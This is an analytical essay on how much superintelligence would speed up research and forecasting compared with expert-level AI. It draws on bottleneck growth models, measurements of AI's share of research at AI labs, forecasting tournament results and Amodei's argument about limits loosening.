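Only output per dollar counts in this model, so a machine that does ten times as much work for the same price has the same effect as one that does the same work for a tenth of the price. "Smarter" can therefore also mean "cheaper" or "available in ten times as many copies", which matters a lot when comparing superintelligence with expert-level AI.

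### Better machines at the same tasks

About two thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries goes to labour, which leaves a share s of one third for machines, materials and buildings. As in the two-task economy, a 1% improvement counts in proportion to that share, so making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by a third of 1%, and further gains bring less and less. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they do now, progress would speed up by a factor of

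(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)) = (3/2)² = 2.25.

The formula for infinite productivity in the whole economy, with the same share and elasticity, gives only 1.5. The difference arises because a laboratory that no longer pays for its machine tasks can spend that third of its budget on researchers and hire 50% more of them, which multiplies progress by another 1.5. One laboratory could do this easily, but if all of them tried at once, they would run short of qualified people and bid up wages. For science as a whole, the true figure is therefore probably between 1.5 and 2.25 for some years.

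Even this assumes that telescopes, particle accelerators and chemical supplies become infinitely productive along with the AI. If AI covers only half of the current machine tasks and the rest stay as they are, the factor falls to 1.44. Benjamin Jones notes that an acceleration of this size would still be worth a great deal. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year has transformed living standards since 1870. At 2.6%, or 1.44 times that rate, people 150 years from now would be about 50 times as rich as today, rather than about 15 times.

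### More tasks for the same machines

AI can also spread to new tasks without getting any better at the old ones. Suppose machines perform half of all research tasks and account for a third of the spending. With θ at −1, this implies that machines are about four times as cost-effective as researchers at the tasks they do. If they took over every remaining task with the same fourfold advantage, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. This happens to equal the gain from infinite intelligence at the old tasks.

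The gain from automating more of research depends on how large an advantage machines have over people. If machines were only just worth using in place of people, automating all of research would not speed up progress.

### What superintelligence adds to AI that is already good

The interesting cases combine the two kinds of improvement. Let g be the gain in machine productivity, and let h be the fraction of today's human research tasks that people still do afterwards. Equation 16 of Benjamin Jones's paper gives the speed-up as

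[g^(−b) · s · (1 − h(1 − γ))/γ + h(1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

The first term in the bracket represents the cost of the machine tasks and the second the cost of the human ones. With θ = −1, s = 1/3 and machines starting at half of all tasks, the expression simplifies to

9 / (2h + (2 − h)/√g)².

The next table applies this formula. "Unchanged" means AI takes over more tasks but performs them only as well as machines perform their current tasks.

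| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Productivity unchanged | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain | Infinite gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 8.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

If a tenfold gain again represents expert-level AI and an infinite gain represents superintelligence, the extra value of superintelligence depends almost entirely on how many tasks remain with people, and it rises as that number falls. Superintelligence makes research only 1.3 times as fast as expert-level AI does when AI has taken over none of those tasks, 2.2 times as fast when it has taken over 50%, and 16 times as fast when it has taken over 90%.

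The effect of one more small improvement follows the same pattern, and in the model it always equals the share of research spending that goes to machines. After a tenfold gain, that share is 14% if AI has taken over no new tasks, 32% if it has taken over half and 75% if it has taken over nine tenths. A funder deciding whether smarter AI is still worth paying for could therefore start by checking the share of spending that goes to machines at laboratories that already use good AI.

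Automating more research tasks can also speed up progress more than improving how well AI does them. Expert-level AI that took over 80% of human research tasks would make progress 9.6 times as fast, slightly more than infinitely good AI could achieve with half of them. Benjamin Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the acceleration that came with the Industrial Revolution. With these starting values, AI cannot reach that threshold without automating just over half of the human tasks, however intelligent it is. Amodei has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of brilliant AI systems working in parallel. Even these systems would fall short of the threshold if they could not do at least half of what researchers now do.

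The largest numbers in the table should be discounted somewhat. At 90% automation, a thousandfold gain in productivity still gives only 133, so 225 is a limit that no real system would come near. In the formula, every research machine also becomes more productive, including the centrifuges. If half of the current machine tasks instead stay at today's productivity, as in the case that gave 1.44, the ceiling drops from 9 to 4 when AI takes over half of the human tasks, and from 225 to 18 when it takes over 90%. At 90%, superintelligence then makes research 2.7 times as fast as expert-level AI does, instead of 16 times. Even if AI took over all the human tasks, progress could not exceed 36 times today's pace unless the instruments improved as well.

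More fundamentally, the table treats range and quality as independent, and they probably aren't. Benjamin Jones notes that one could instead think of machines as having some productivity at every task, often zero, and taking over a task once they become cost-effective at it. A smarter system would then handle more tasks as well as perform them better. If expert-level AI handled half of the human tasks with a tenfold gain, and superintelligence handled 90% with a hundredfold gain, superintelligence would make research 14 times as fast. If superintelligence still handled only half, it would make research 1.6 times as fast.

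Falling prices can produce some of the speedup that people might credit to superintelligence. If the cost of running expert-level AI fell by a factor of ten, research would move from the tenfold column to the hundredfold column without any system becoming smarter. Cheaper copies could also take over tasks that were previously too expensive to automate, but not tasks that expert-level AI can't do at all. The case for superintelligence in this model therefore rests mainly on tasks that people still do because no existing system is smart enough to do them. If people still do a task because it needs hands, a laboratory or a legal signature, a smarter system helps only if it can find a way around that requirement.

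### How strong the bottlenecks in research are

The results are about as sensitive to θ as the growth models are to σ. With half of the human tasks automated and the other starting values unchanged, raising the gain from tenfold to infinite multiplies progress by 1.5 if θ is −2, by 2.2 if it is −1, and by 4.9 if it is −1/2. At 90% automation, these multiples are 5, 16 and 158.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They used a formula for research output much like the model's, observed how output varied with the inputs, and estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1.

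The sign is impressively consistent across many fields. But the study measured what happens when the people on a project vary, while the model depends on what happens when the machines do, and the two could easily differ. Collaborators on a paper differ in ability far less than a calculator differs from a clerk, so the estimates cover a narrow range. The model extends them to gains of a hundredfold and more by assuming that θ stays the same throughout. The real bottlenecks could be weaker than the estimates imply, because researchers can reorganise a project around a new machine in ways that they can't reorganise it around a slightly better colleague. They could also be stronger, because two people with doctorates can substitute for each other more easily than an AI can substitute for a missing particle accelerator.

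Benjamin Jones also argues from history that if people have become vastly better at some important research task and progress has not exploded, θ must be low. Like Charles Jones, he gives the example of computers, which have sped up matrix inversion far more than they have sped up economics. He also mentions microscopes, telescopes and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins but by itself has not made drug design much faster. In a comment on his paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall adds particle physics, where computing transformed several key tasks but people still perform a large share of the important ones, partly because new tools create new work for them.

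These examples make it hard to believe that θ is zero or above, because progress could then grow without limit as one task improved. They are much less informative about whether θ is −1 or closer to zero. Suppose calculation once took up 5% of research spending and then became free. The model gives a speed-up of 11% at θ = −1 and 29% at θ = −1/4. Nobody could reliably tell these two speed-ups apart in the history of a science, especially if discoveries were getting harder over the same period and computers partly offset this. Yet the value of superintelligence would be vastly different at θ = −1 and θ = −1/4.

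Benjamin Jones would like researchers to run experiments that break a research project into tasks, vary how much AI or human effort goes into each one, and track how the result changes. This would measure θ for machines directly, and separately for each field. It would also reveal a weakness of ordinary AI benchmarks, which report the average percentage of correct answers. An average is a sensible score for an exam, but in designing a rocket, where one mistake can ruin the whole, a system that is excellent at most steps and poor at a few is worth much less than its average suggests.

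### A burst of progress and what remains of it

All of these multiples describe the moment just after AI improves. How long the acceleration lasts depends on another parameter, φ, which measures how past progress affects new progress. In the model,

progress per year = constant × Z^φ × research effort,

where Z is the level that the outcome has already reached, and research effort includes the contribution of AI. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, researchers have already found the easy ideas and the rest take more work. For outcomes that people track as a percentage growth rate, such as income per head or the number of transistors on a chip, a one-time improvement in AI gradually loses its effect on growth whenever φ is below 1. Benjamin Jones cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that finds it below 1 in both cases.

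The boost to growth can fade quickly. For example, if φ = −2 and an outcome improves by 2% a year because research effort grows by 6% a year, a ninefold speed-up raises growth to 18% at first. Growth falls to about 4% after ten years and eventually returns to 2%, although the outcome stays about twice as high as it would otherwise have been. Superintelligence's advantage over expert-level AI also shrinks, from an initial ratio of 16 to 2.5 in the long run. With 90% of human tasks automated, the 225-fold speed-up from superintelligence would eventually leave the outcome about 6 times as high, and the 14-fold speed-up from expert-level AI would leave it about 2.4 times as high.

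This assumes that AI improves once and then stops. If AI keeps improving, a new burst can start before the last one fades. Growth of 2.6% a year, which would make people 50 times as rich in 150 years, needs something like these repeated bursts. Benjamin Jones's model also leaves out feedback like Jones and Tonetti's flywheel, which could matter most in AI research.

The whole economy and human health have their own bottlenecks, beyond those within a single field. Someone who no longer risks heart disease can still die of cancer or develop dementia, so a large increase in lifespan requires progress against many diseases at once. Benjamin Jones calls this the "double bottleneck". The range of AI's abilities therefore matters both across the tasks within a field and across fields.

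### How much research AI already does

One can try to measure the automation share. PaperBench, a 2025 test, broke the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 steps, and the best AI at the time could replicate 21% of the work. AI companies have since begun to publish figures on their own research.

OpenAI released its second *Research acceleration* report in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

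These figures are a first measure of how far AI has spread through research, but 46% isn't the share of research that has been automated, because it covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If they had handed over a third of their work, agents would have been completing about 15% of the total. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise could reflect better choices of task. In the model, a task is automated only when AI is cost-effective at it, and an agent can complete a task without being cost-effective.

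If bottlenecks are strong, the spread between 79% and 25% matters more than the average. The two rates average 52%, but their harmonic mean, which is the right average when θ = −1, is 38%. A success rate isn't quite the same as productivity, so this illustrates only the direction of the effect. OpenAI expects something similar in its own work. It wrote in the first report, from September, that the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles recede. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

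Some bottlenecks also seem to be easing. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance has fallen this year because agents are good at fixing them, and one team has stopped holding the sessions.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to what the model needs because it covers all of the company's AI research and development, not just the tasks that people delegate. Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Anthropic's index weights tasks by the human time they take. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy.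 "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, so even the 26% includes some human work. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the index.

According to the table, the speed-up would be between 1.2 and 4 if AI had fully taken over a quarter of human research tasks. The evaluation organisation METR tried to measure the actual speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, it found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of this. The figure is consistent with the model, but almost any modest acceleration would be. Outsiders can't check METR's judgement about the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the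 evidence that METR found most informative.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses a measure that shows a much larger jump: how well 13 of OpenAI's models, before any fine-tuning, predict a fixed sample of the company's code. According to OpenAI's data, the prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. If AI assistance alone caused this speedup, the model with θ = −1 implies that AI has taken over at least 43% of human research tasks, even if it is infinitely productive at those tasks. But the model describes progress per dollar, and OpenAI's computing power has grown significantly since 2025, so some of the sevenfold rise probably comes from spending more. The bottlenecks in AI research may also be weaker than θ = −1 implies.

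None of these figures measures how far AI has taken over choosing what to study, which takes few hours but can determine whether the rest of the work is worth doing. OpenAI's researchers still complain about the agents' judgement. In interviews summarised by The Rundown AI, they said people had come up with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, its successor, they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

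## The view that human judgement is already near its limit in many tasks

The models of growth and research put no limit on how well a machine can do any one task. Progress slows in them because other tasks or inputs run short. A separate argument is that people may already do many kinds of judgement about as well as anything could. If so, superintelligence could do this work more cheaply but not much better, even if laboratories and power plants were unlimited.

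In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend this argument, which they first made in an earlier essay. They think there are relatively few real tasks in which AI can leave people far behind, as it has in chess. In many others they expect high irreducible error, which no method can remove because the outcome is partly random or unmeasurable, and they believe trained people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

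### What irreducible error means for a forecast

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, the chance of an event is p, and a forecaster says q. The forecaster's expected score is

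p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Here p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and (q − p)² is the error the forecaster adds. If a party has a 70% chance of winning an election, a perfect forecaster says 70% and still scores 0.21 on average, while someone who says 60% scores 0.22. A mistake of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score, so a small gap between two forecasters' scores can reflect a real difference in skill.

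The limit also depends on what people know. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that irreducible error isn't a fixed number, and that better polls and better training improve forecasts. But they deny that forecasting rewards enormous amounts of calculation, as chess does. They think a well-trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data.

The original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, also counts people's ability to use tools, including AI, as part of human intelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that this makes the claim true by definition, because every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the forecasting prediction, which mentions only simple tools. But it matters for the value of superintelligence, because if people forecast much better with a superintelligent assistant than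 with an expert-level one, the superintelligence is worth having even if the improvement is counted as human.

### Rounder balls and gaps between facts

In March 2026, François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, gave a more general reason to expect a ceiling. He regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so raising it is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower. Once the ball is nearly round, more polishing hardly changes it. Chollet doesn't think clever people have quite reached the bound. He also grants that machines are faster and have better memories, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from ordinary tools.

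His comparison explains why a limit could exist but not where it is. People could be at 95% of the limit in one task and 20% in another, and the only way to find out is to measure.

The investor Clifford Sosin argues that human judgement is limited by how few facts people have about the world. They use reasoning to fill the gaps. In coding, mathematics and most office work, the known facts are a good guide to what lies between them and people can check the answers, so better reasoning helps a great deal. But in his view, most of what matters comes out of complex systems, where the known facts are a much poorer guide. A smarter reasoner fills the gaps faster and better but doesn't produce new facts.

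This is true, but filling gaps can be very valuable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of protein structures, where people had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold, which learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, reached about 90%. The same reply mentions theorem proving, and Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since made that example much stronger. People weren't near the limit of the task in either field. Both fields have definite answers and little randomness, so Sosin would expect AI to do well in them. These examples don't refute what Narayanan and Kapoor say about elections, but they show that a long stall in human experts' progress is poor evidence that they have reached a task's limit.

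### Why chaos limits prediction

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points soon lead to completely different results, even if nothing about the system is random. Weather is the standard example. Suppose that any error in measuring today's weather grows tenfold every four days, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error is as large as the usual difference between two randomly chosen days. If the initial error is a fraction e of that size, the forecast lasts

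T = 4 × log₁₀(1/e) days.

| Initial error | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8 days |
| 0.1% | 12 days |
| 0.01% | 16 days |
| 0.001% | 20 days |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same four days. Going from 8 days to 30 would require measurements about 300,000 times as good. The numbers are illustrative, but any constant rate of growth gives the same pattern.

The forecaster's intelligence does not appear in this formula. A superintelligence with perfect equations and unlimited computing power would get the same eight days from the 1% measurements as anyone else with perfect equations. It could do better than today's forecasters only if their models add their own errors, or if it found a way to measure the weather more accurately.

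Weather models do add errors of their own. In recent years, AI models trained on decades of past weather, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, have beaten leading physics-based models on most standard measures for forecasts of up to about ten days, with far less computing per forecast. Both kinds of model start from much the same estimate of the current weather, so the physics-based models had not made full use of the measurements. This counts against assuming that the best existing method is close to the limit. But the AI models have extended useful forecasts only modestly, as one would expect if chaos limits how far ahead the weather can be predicted. The gain also came from specialised programs, not from general intelligence above the human level.

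Lawfare applies the lesson to AI forecasts of world affairs. It quotes Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the "butterfly effect", who concluded that precise forecasts of the very distant future seem to be "nonexistent". The analogy is reasonable but loose, because politics has no equations for calculating how fast forecast errors grow. Even chaotic systems have predictable features. Nobody can forecast London's temperature on a particular day two years from now, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January.

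### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting tournaments test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction fairly directly. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on questions that range from geopolitics to Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

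where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts the average score back into a ratio, as though every question were yes-or-no.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
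| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found the professionals so far ahead of the bots that luck was a very unlikely explanation (p = 0.00001). By spring 2026, it could not confirm that they were ahead (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37, 99 questions). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a still smaller gap. The best individuals still lead, but their lead is shrinking. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

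The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, shows a similar trend. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the superforecasters lead by 0.017 Brier points. This gap is larger than it sounds, because if the superforecasters were perfect, the AI would typically be off by 13 percentage points. The institute extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026.

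AI systems likely reached parity with superforecasters somewhat sooner. In July, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. As recently as April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had identified these as the questions on which superforecasters had a commanding lead, with a score of 80.3 against 75.8 for the nearest AI.

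Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest here, but its main complaint is fair. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute that runs ForecastBench admits that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The Metaculus results are better evidence because people and bots answered the same questions in the same week.

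AI has caught up with trained forecasters but has not clearly passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, though it looked much safer in mid-2025. We can't yet tell from the results whether AI has reached a ceiling or will keep improving past the human level. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight pairs of otherwise identical bots, and in every pair the one that reasoned for longer did better. This suggests that calculation matters more than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. But these bots were still below the level of the best people, so we can't infer much about what more reasoning would achieve above that level.

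### How much room is left above the experts

Some evidence points to a ceiling. On ForecastBench's questions from prediction platforms, forecasters see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters, human and AI, and found that 442 did worse than the price they were shown and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. This makes AI's tie with the superforecasters on these questions less impressive, because anyone who stays close to the price will do about equally well. However, a correction for 527 tests can easily hide a small but real advantage.

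Narayanan and Kapoor use elections as an example, and the US midterms in November 2026 offered another test of market prices. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the firm's forecasters a Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket. The count in Alaska was unfinished, but either result there would leave the forecasters ahead. The gap suggests that the market was not at the limit, but about four fifths of it comes from Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, where the forecasters gave the Democrats better odds than the market did and the Democrats won. A single correct hunch about the national mood could explain the forecasters' advantage in all four states.

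Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis which found that, for most of the campaign, the markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators. The analysis did not include AI forecasts. Both methods may be near the limit of possible accuracy, or they may be about equally accurate because they rely on the same polls.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much better an ideal forecaster could be. He is responding to Daniel Reeves, who thinks people are already near the limit. In 2010 Reeves and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on box-office takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. Reeves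 and his colleagues had checked for this by looking only at mismatched teams, and the markets' advantage was still small. But skilled forecasters on Metaculus, where many questions are geopolitical, improve on simple guessing by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 in the sports data. So at least some of the uncertainty that looks irreducible in sport doesn't carry over to politics.

Alexander then guesses the remaining room by analogy with three earlier advances:

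- If AI improves on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, then for an event that is going to happen and that a market puts at 50%, an ideal forecaster would say 54% on average.
- If AI improves on the best human team by as much as that team improved on ordinary superforecasters, the figure is 56%.
- If people are as far from ideal forecasting as chess champions were from ideal chess, it is 62%. The best chess programs can now beat top players even after giving up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns.

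Alexander admits that this is a rough calculation, and he puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. His figures imply that Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about whether AI will outperform people and still be roughly right that it can't do so by much. An extra 4 to 12 percentage points would be valuable to a government or an insurer that acts on thousands of forecasts, but it would still be far from perfect foresight. Forecasting scores also don't measure the skill of noticing which questions to ask. Alexander thinks a much better forecaster would be more likely to spot the risk of a pandemic before anyone thought to ask about it.

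Even these gains may not require better judgement. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdraws his claim of a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he isn't neutral. He still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but he now considers judgement less important, because people often use it in place of research they have no time to do. An AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If he is right, much of the remaining improvement could come from expert-level AI that is merely fast and thorough. Using more bots doesn't help by itself, though. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

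### Changing production without better judgement

The economist Noah Smith thinks individual human judgement may well be near its limit, but he still expects AI to transform production, partly because AI systems can be copied. As with Coey's digital workers, their number grows with investment instead of the birth rate, and robots extend this to physical work. None of this requires AI to be smarter than people, so it is not a reason to build AI beyond the expert level.

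Smith also expects AI to capture knowledge that no single person has. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody at Zeiss knows how the company does it, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread across its employees, who aren't always aware of them. Competitors therefore can't steal the skill or acquire it by hiring Zeiss's employees. Chinese rare-earth refiners have a similar advantage, built up over four decades.

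A rival refiner could give its workers smart glasses and sensor gloves, and let AI search the recordings for small improvements to try. Many trials would fail, but the plant could quickly adopt the changes that worked. This takes speed and the ability to process a lot of data, which expert-level AI would have. The AI would still need a working plant and time for the trials, so it would speed up learning from experience without replacing it. Smith warns that firms may invest less in new methods if competitors can reproduce them easily.

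His most speculative reason concerns what he calls "cloud laws", regularities that are real but too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Linguists never found simple rules that account for how people talk, yet AI learned to write fluently from examples. Smith suggests that economies, turbulence or the hot plasma in fusion reactors might follow similar laws. If they do, some of the error that looks irreducible would only reflect the limits of human understanding.

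Smith says this wouldn't depend on how smart AI is compared with a single human, because the advantage lies in memory and in finding patterns in vast amounts of data. But a system that grasps what no group of people can is still superhuman at that task. This is therefore the only one of Smith's three reasons that gives AI beyond the expert level a value of its own. It doesn't necessarily require superintelligence, since AlphaFold and the weather models found such patterns though they can do almost nothing else. A general superintelligence would add the most if the hard part were working out where to look.

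### Controlling what nobody can predict

People can sometimes control a system that they can't predict far ahead. In the weather example, errors grew tenfold in four days, which made long forecasts unreliable. If an operator could measure and correct such a system every day, errors would grow by a factor of only 1.8 between corrections, and the operator could keep the system on course indefinitely without forecasting more than a day ahead. Similarly, someone balancing a broomstick on one palm can't say which way it would eventually fall, but can keep it upright with small, quick movements. Chaos even makes control easier, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect.

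Control of this kind requires frequent measurements and a way to act on the system. Engineers have both in a chemical plant, but nobody has both for the weather. The intelligence required varies widely. A thermostat needs none to control a room's temperature, while a plasma with many interacting instabilities may need a controller that can identify which of thousands of possible adjustments will help. Superhuman ability could be valuable there even if it didn't allow forecasts to reach any further ahead. In an election, control would mean changing voters' minds, and persuasion is the other task in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do little better than trained people.

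## The view that limits bind at first and loosen later

In both the growth models and the argument about human judgement, the limits on AI are more or less fixed. Dario Amodei argues in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that they are tight at first and loosen over the years as AI finds ways around them. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, so he has a financial interest in people believing him.

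Amodei's forecasts are about what he calls powerful AI. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment. This puts it a little above expert-level AI and short of superintelligence. Amodei also calls it "Expert-Level Science and Engineering".

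### Two extremes and five limits

Amodei rejects two extreme positions. One is that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, because it would keep improving itself and solve every technical problem almost at once. He objects that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, no matter who does the work. The other is that the need for data and social obstacles already limit the rate of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. This is close to the bottleneck argument, and he doesn't dismiss it. He says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised it seriously, though he doubts they fully hold it.

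He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of really smart people would drastically speed up progress. This argument depends as much on the number of people as on their intelligence. Many copies of an expert-level AI would also be such a group, so his reply could be correct even if superintelligence added little beyond what they could do.

Amodei prefers to ask how much, and how soon, greater intelligence helps with each task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He asks what would similarly limit progress once intelligence is plentiful, and lists five limits.

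| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another, so a cancer cure may take some minimum time | Experiments on cells that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Faster construction of a bigger accelerator |
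| Intrinsic complexity | Even very powerful AI could predict the paths of three bodies orbiting one another only slightly further ahead | In biology, tools that isolate or change one part of a complicated system; in chaotic systems, very little |
| Constraints from humans | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators | Better-run clinical trials, places with less bureaucracy, and science that makes trials cheaper or less necessary |
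| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy | Nothing |

His main idea, shown in the last column, is that these limits determine what intelligence can achieve in the short run, but over time intelligence can work on the limits themselves. He expects none of them to disappear completely, and he thinks AI with good values would respect some of the human constraints even where it could evade them.

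This view is a good answer to the assumption that smarter AI leaves the scarce inputs as they are. But the old limits still apply while a new method is being developed. For example, researchers who want to replace an animal experiment with one on cells first have to check that the two agree, and the animal experiment takes as long as it always did. Amodei gives dates for biology, but without dates the view is hard to refute, because its defenders can explain slow progress by saying that the long run hasn't started yet.

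### Ten times as many discoveries

Amodei imagines AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs the people or robots who run them, and invents new methods. Many biologists say that AI can analyse their data better but can't give them better data, and he thinks they are imagining only a tool for analysis. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made roughly once a year. These are often techniques for measuring or altering living things precisely, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing, mRNA vaccines and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it. He thinks the world could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast if it had many more talented researchers, and he gives four reasons.

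He points out that very few people make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Skill is probably part of it, but an early success also brings money, equipment and good students, so the same people would keep making discoveries even if they were no more talented than their rivals.

He also argues that people could have made many of the discoveries years earlier. He writes that biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. The history supports him only in part. In 1987, Japanese researchers found an odd repeated sequence in the DNA of one bacterium, and nobody knew what it did. To find out, someone had to notice that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and the sequence databases needed for this barely existed before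 the late 1990s. Francisco Mojica noticed the match in 2003, and several journals rejected his paper before one published it in 2005. Experiments confirmed the immune function in 2007. Only a year later, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that the system attacks DNA and suggested that people could aim it at sequences of their choice. It then took until 2012 to identify the parts and make them programmable, which two groups did independently within months of each other.

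So researchers spent most of the 25 years waiting for sequence data and doing experiments that built on one another. The idea of using CRISPR as a tool came roughly a year after the knowledge it depended on. More talent might have helped, because only a handful of people studied the repeats in the 1990s, but it could hardly have removed most of the delay.

mRNA vaccines are a better example for Amodei, because their pioneer, Katalin Karikó, struggled for years to get funding. What she lacked was support, though, and a smarter researcher might have struggled just as much. AI would help here mainly by making research so cheap that unpopular ideas get a try.

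His third reason is that successful projects are often small, or began as afterthoughts, so ingenuity must matter more than money. But we can't know that without also counting the small projects that failed. Some of the successes were also expensive. The first human genome took an international project 13 years and about $3 billion. AlphaFold, which Amodei considers a proof of principle, relied on half a century of laboratory measurements.

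Finally, he thinks that many or most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on them all at once. This would produce more discoveries, but each one would take as long as before. Suppose a discovery needs three years of laboratory work after someone has the idea, and AI raises the number of new projects from one a year to ten. For the first three years, only projects started before the increase finish. That gives 23 discoveries after five years instead of 50, and 73 after ten years instead of 100. Amodei accepts that some delay of this kind is unavoidable, which is why he is very sceptical of a century of progress in one year but open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten.

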